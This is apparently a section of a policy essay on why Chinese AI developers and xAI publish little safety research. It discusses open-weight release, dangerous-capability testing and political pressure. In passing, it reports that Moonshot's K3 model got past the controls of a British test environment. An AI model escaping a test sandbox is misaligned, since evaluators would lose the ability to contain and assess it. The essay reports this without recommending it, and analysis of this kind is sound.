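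### Does open release discourage safety work?

The four explanations leave out a practical difference between the American leaders and many Chinese developers, who let people download their models. Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI do to prevent misuse, such as filtering requests, looking for suspicious patterns and banning accounts, depends on running the model themselves. These measures don't work on downloaded copies, so a company that plans to give its model away gets less protection from each yuan it spends on safeguards.

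Licences can't replace these controls. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the software company noze, the model's licence works like an ordinary permissive one apart from the security review for the largest hosting businesses. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash without that condition. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement with some hosting businesses and branding on some products. Terms like these may protect revenue, but a criminal with a downloaded copy will ignore them.

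Open release should give developers more reason to test, because they cannot recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. So openness can help explain why Chinese companies invest little in monitoring, but not why they published so few dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI ran such tests for gpt-oss-120b, its open model of August 2025, by retraining it to be as good as possible at biological and cyber misuse. It did so even though the model was well behind the frontier, with a lower ECI score than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1.

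Alibaba kept Qwen 3.5 Max closed, and the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests for that model either.

Openness may still weaken each company's motive for restraint. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If DeepSeek's next model will give everyone the same hacking skills in two months, Z.ai does little for safety by withholding its own model, and it loses users in the meantime.

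### xAI and the timing of outside pressure

xAI is the main obstacle to treating distance from the frontier as the whole cause. Grok 4's ECI score of 147.4 was level with that of OpenAI's o3 and less than three points below GPT-5's. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the computation behind it is more than seven times the figure for GPT-5. xAI therefore lacked neither ability nor chips, yet its record of safety papers was as empty as Z.ai's.

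xAI had published a safety framework and some tests of dangerous capabilities. Z.ai and Moonshot began in much the same way in 2026, with scores on hacking tests, a delayed release and a restricted model, but no programme of basic research. Getting close to the frontier may push companies to measure and contain the dangers in their own products. But the open-ended study of interpretability or deception, which makes up much of Anthropic's output, seems to need another cause as well.

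Other pressures on Chinese companies grew as their models improved, so the steps they took in 2026 do not clearly support even this narrower claim. In July Xi Jinping made what DigiChina identifies as his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that the US government that month accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model and using banned Nvidia chips. When GLM-5.3 appeared in August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) described White House plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese AI camps. China's new governance framework followed in September. Companies that hoped to keep selling abroad had reason to look responsible regardless of how capable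 their models were.

Outside pressure explains Moonshot's behaviour better than Z.ai's. Moonshot had been publicly accused, its K3 had got past the controls of a British test environment, and its models were not especially good at hacking. Z.ai acted before the September framework, on the model whose ability to write attacks had just more than doubled. It said the speed of the change had surprised it. Z.ai had a model to promote, but its statement fits the benchmark results.

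Biological risk would be a more revealing case than hacking, because a chatbot that is good at planning experiments with pathogens has few legitimate buyers and little advertising value. If a Chinese developer finds that its model is good at this, and publishes the tests before a regulator or a foreign government asks for them, it will be much harder to dismiss the explanation that the developer was silent earlier because its models were behind the frontier.
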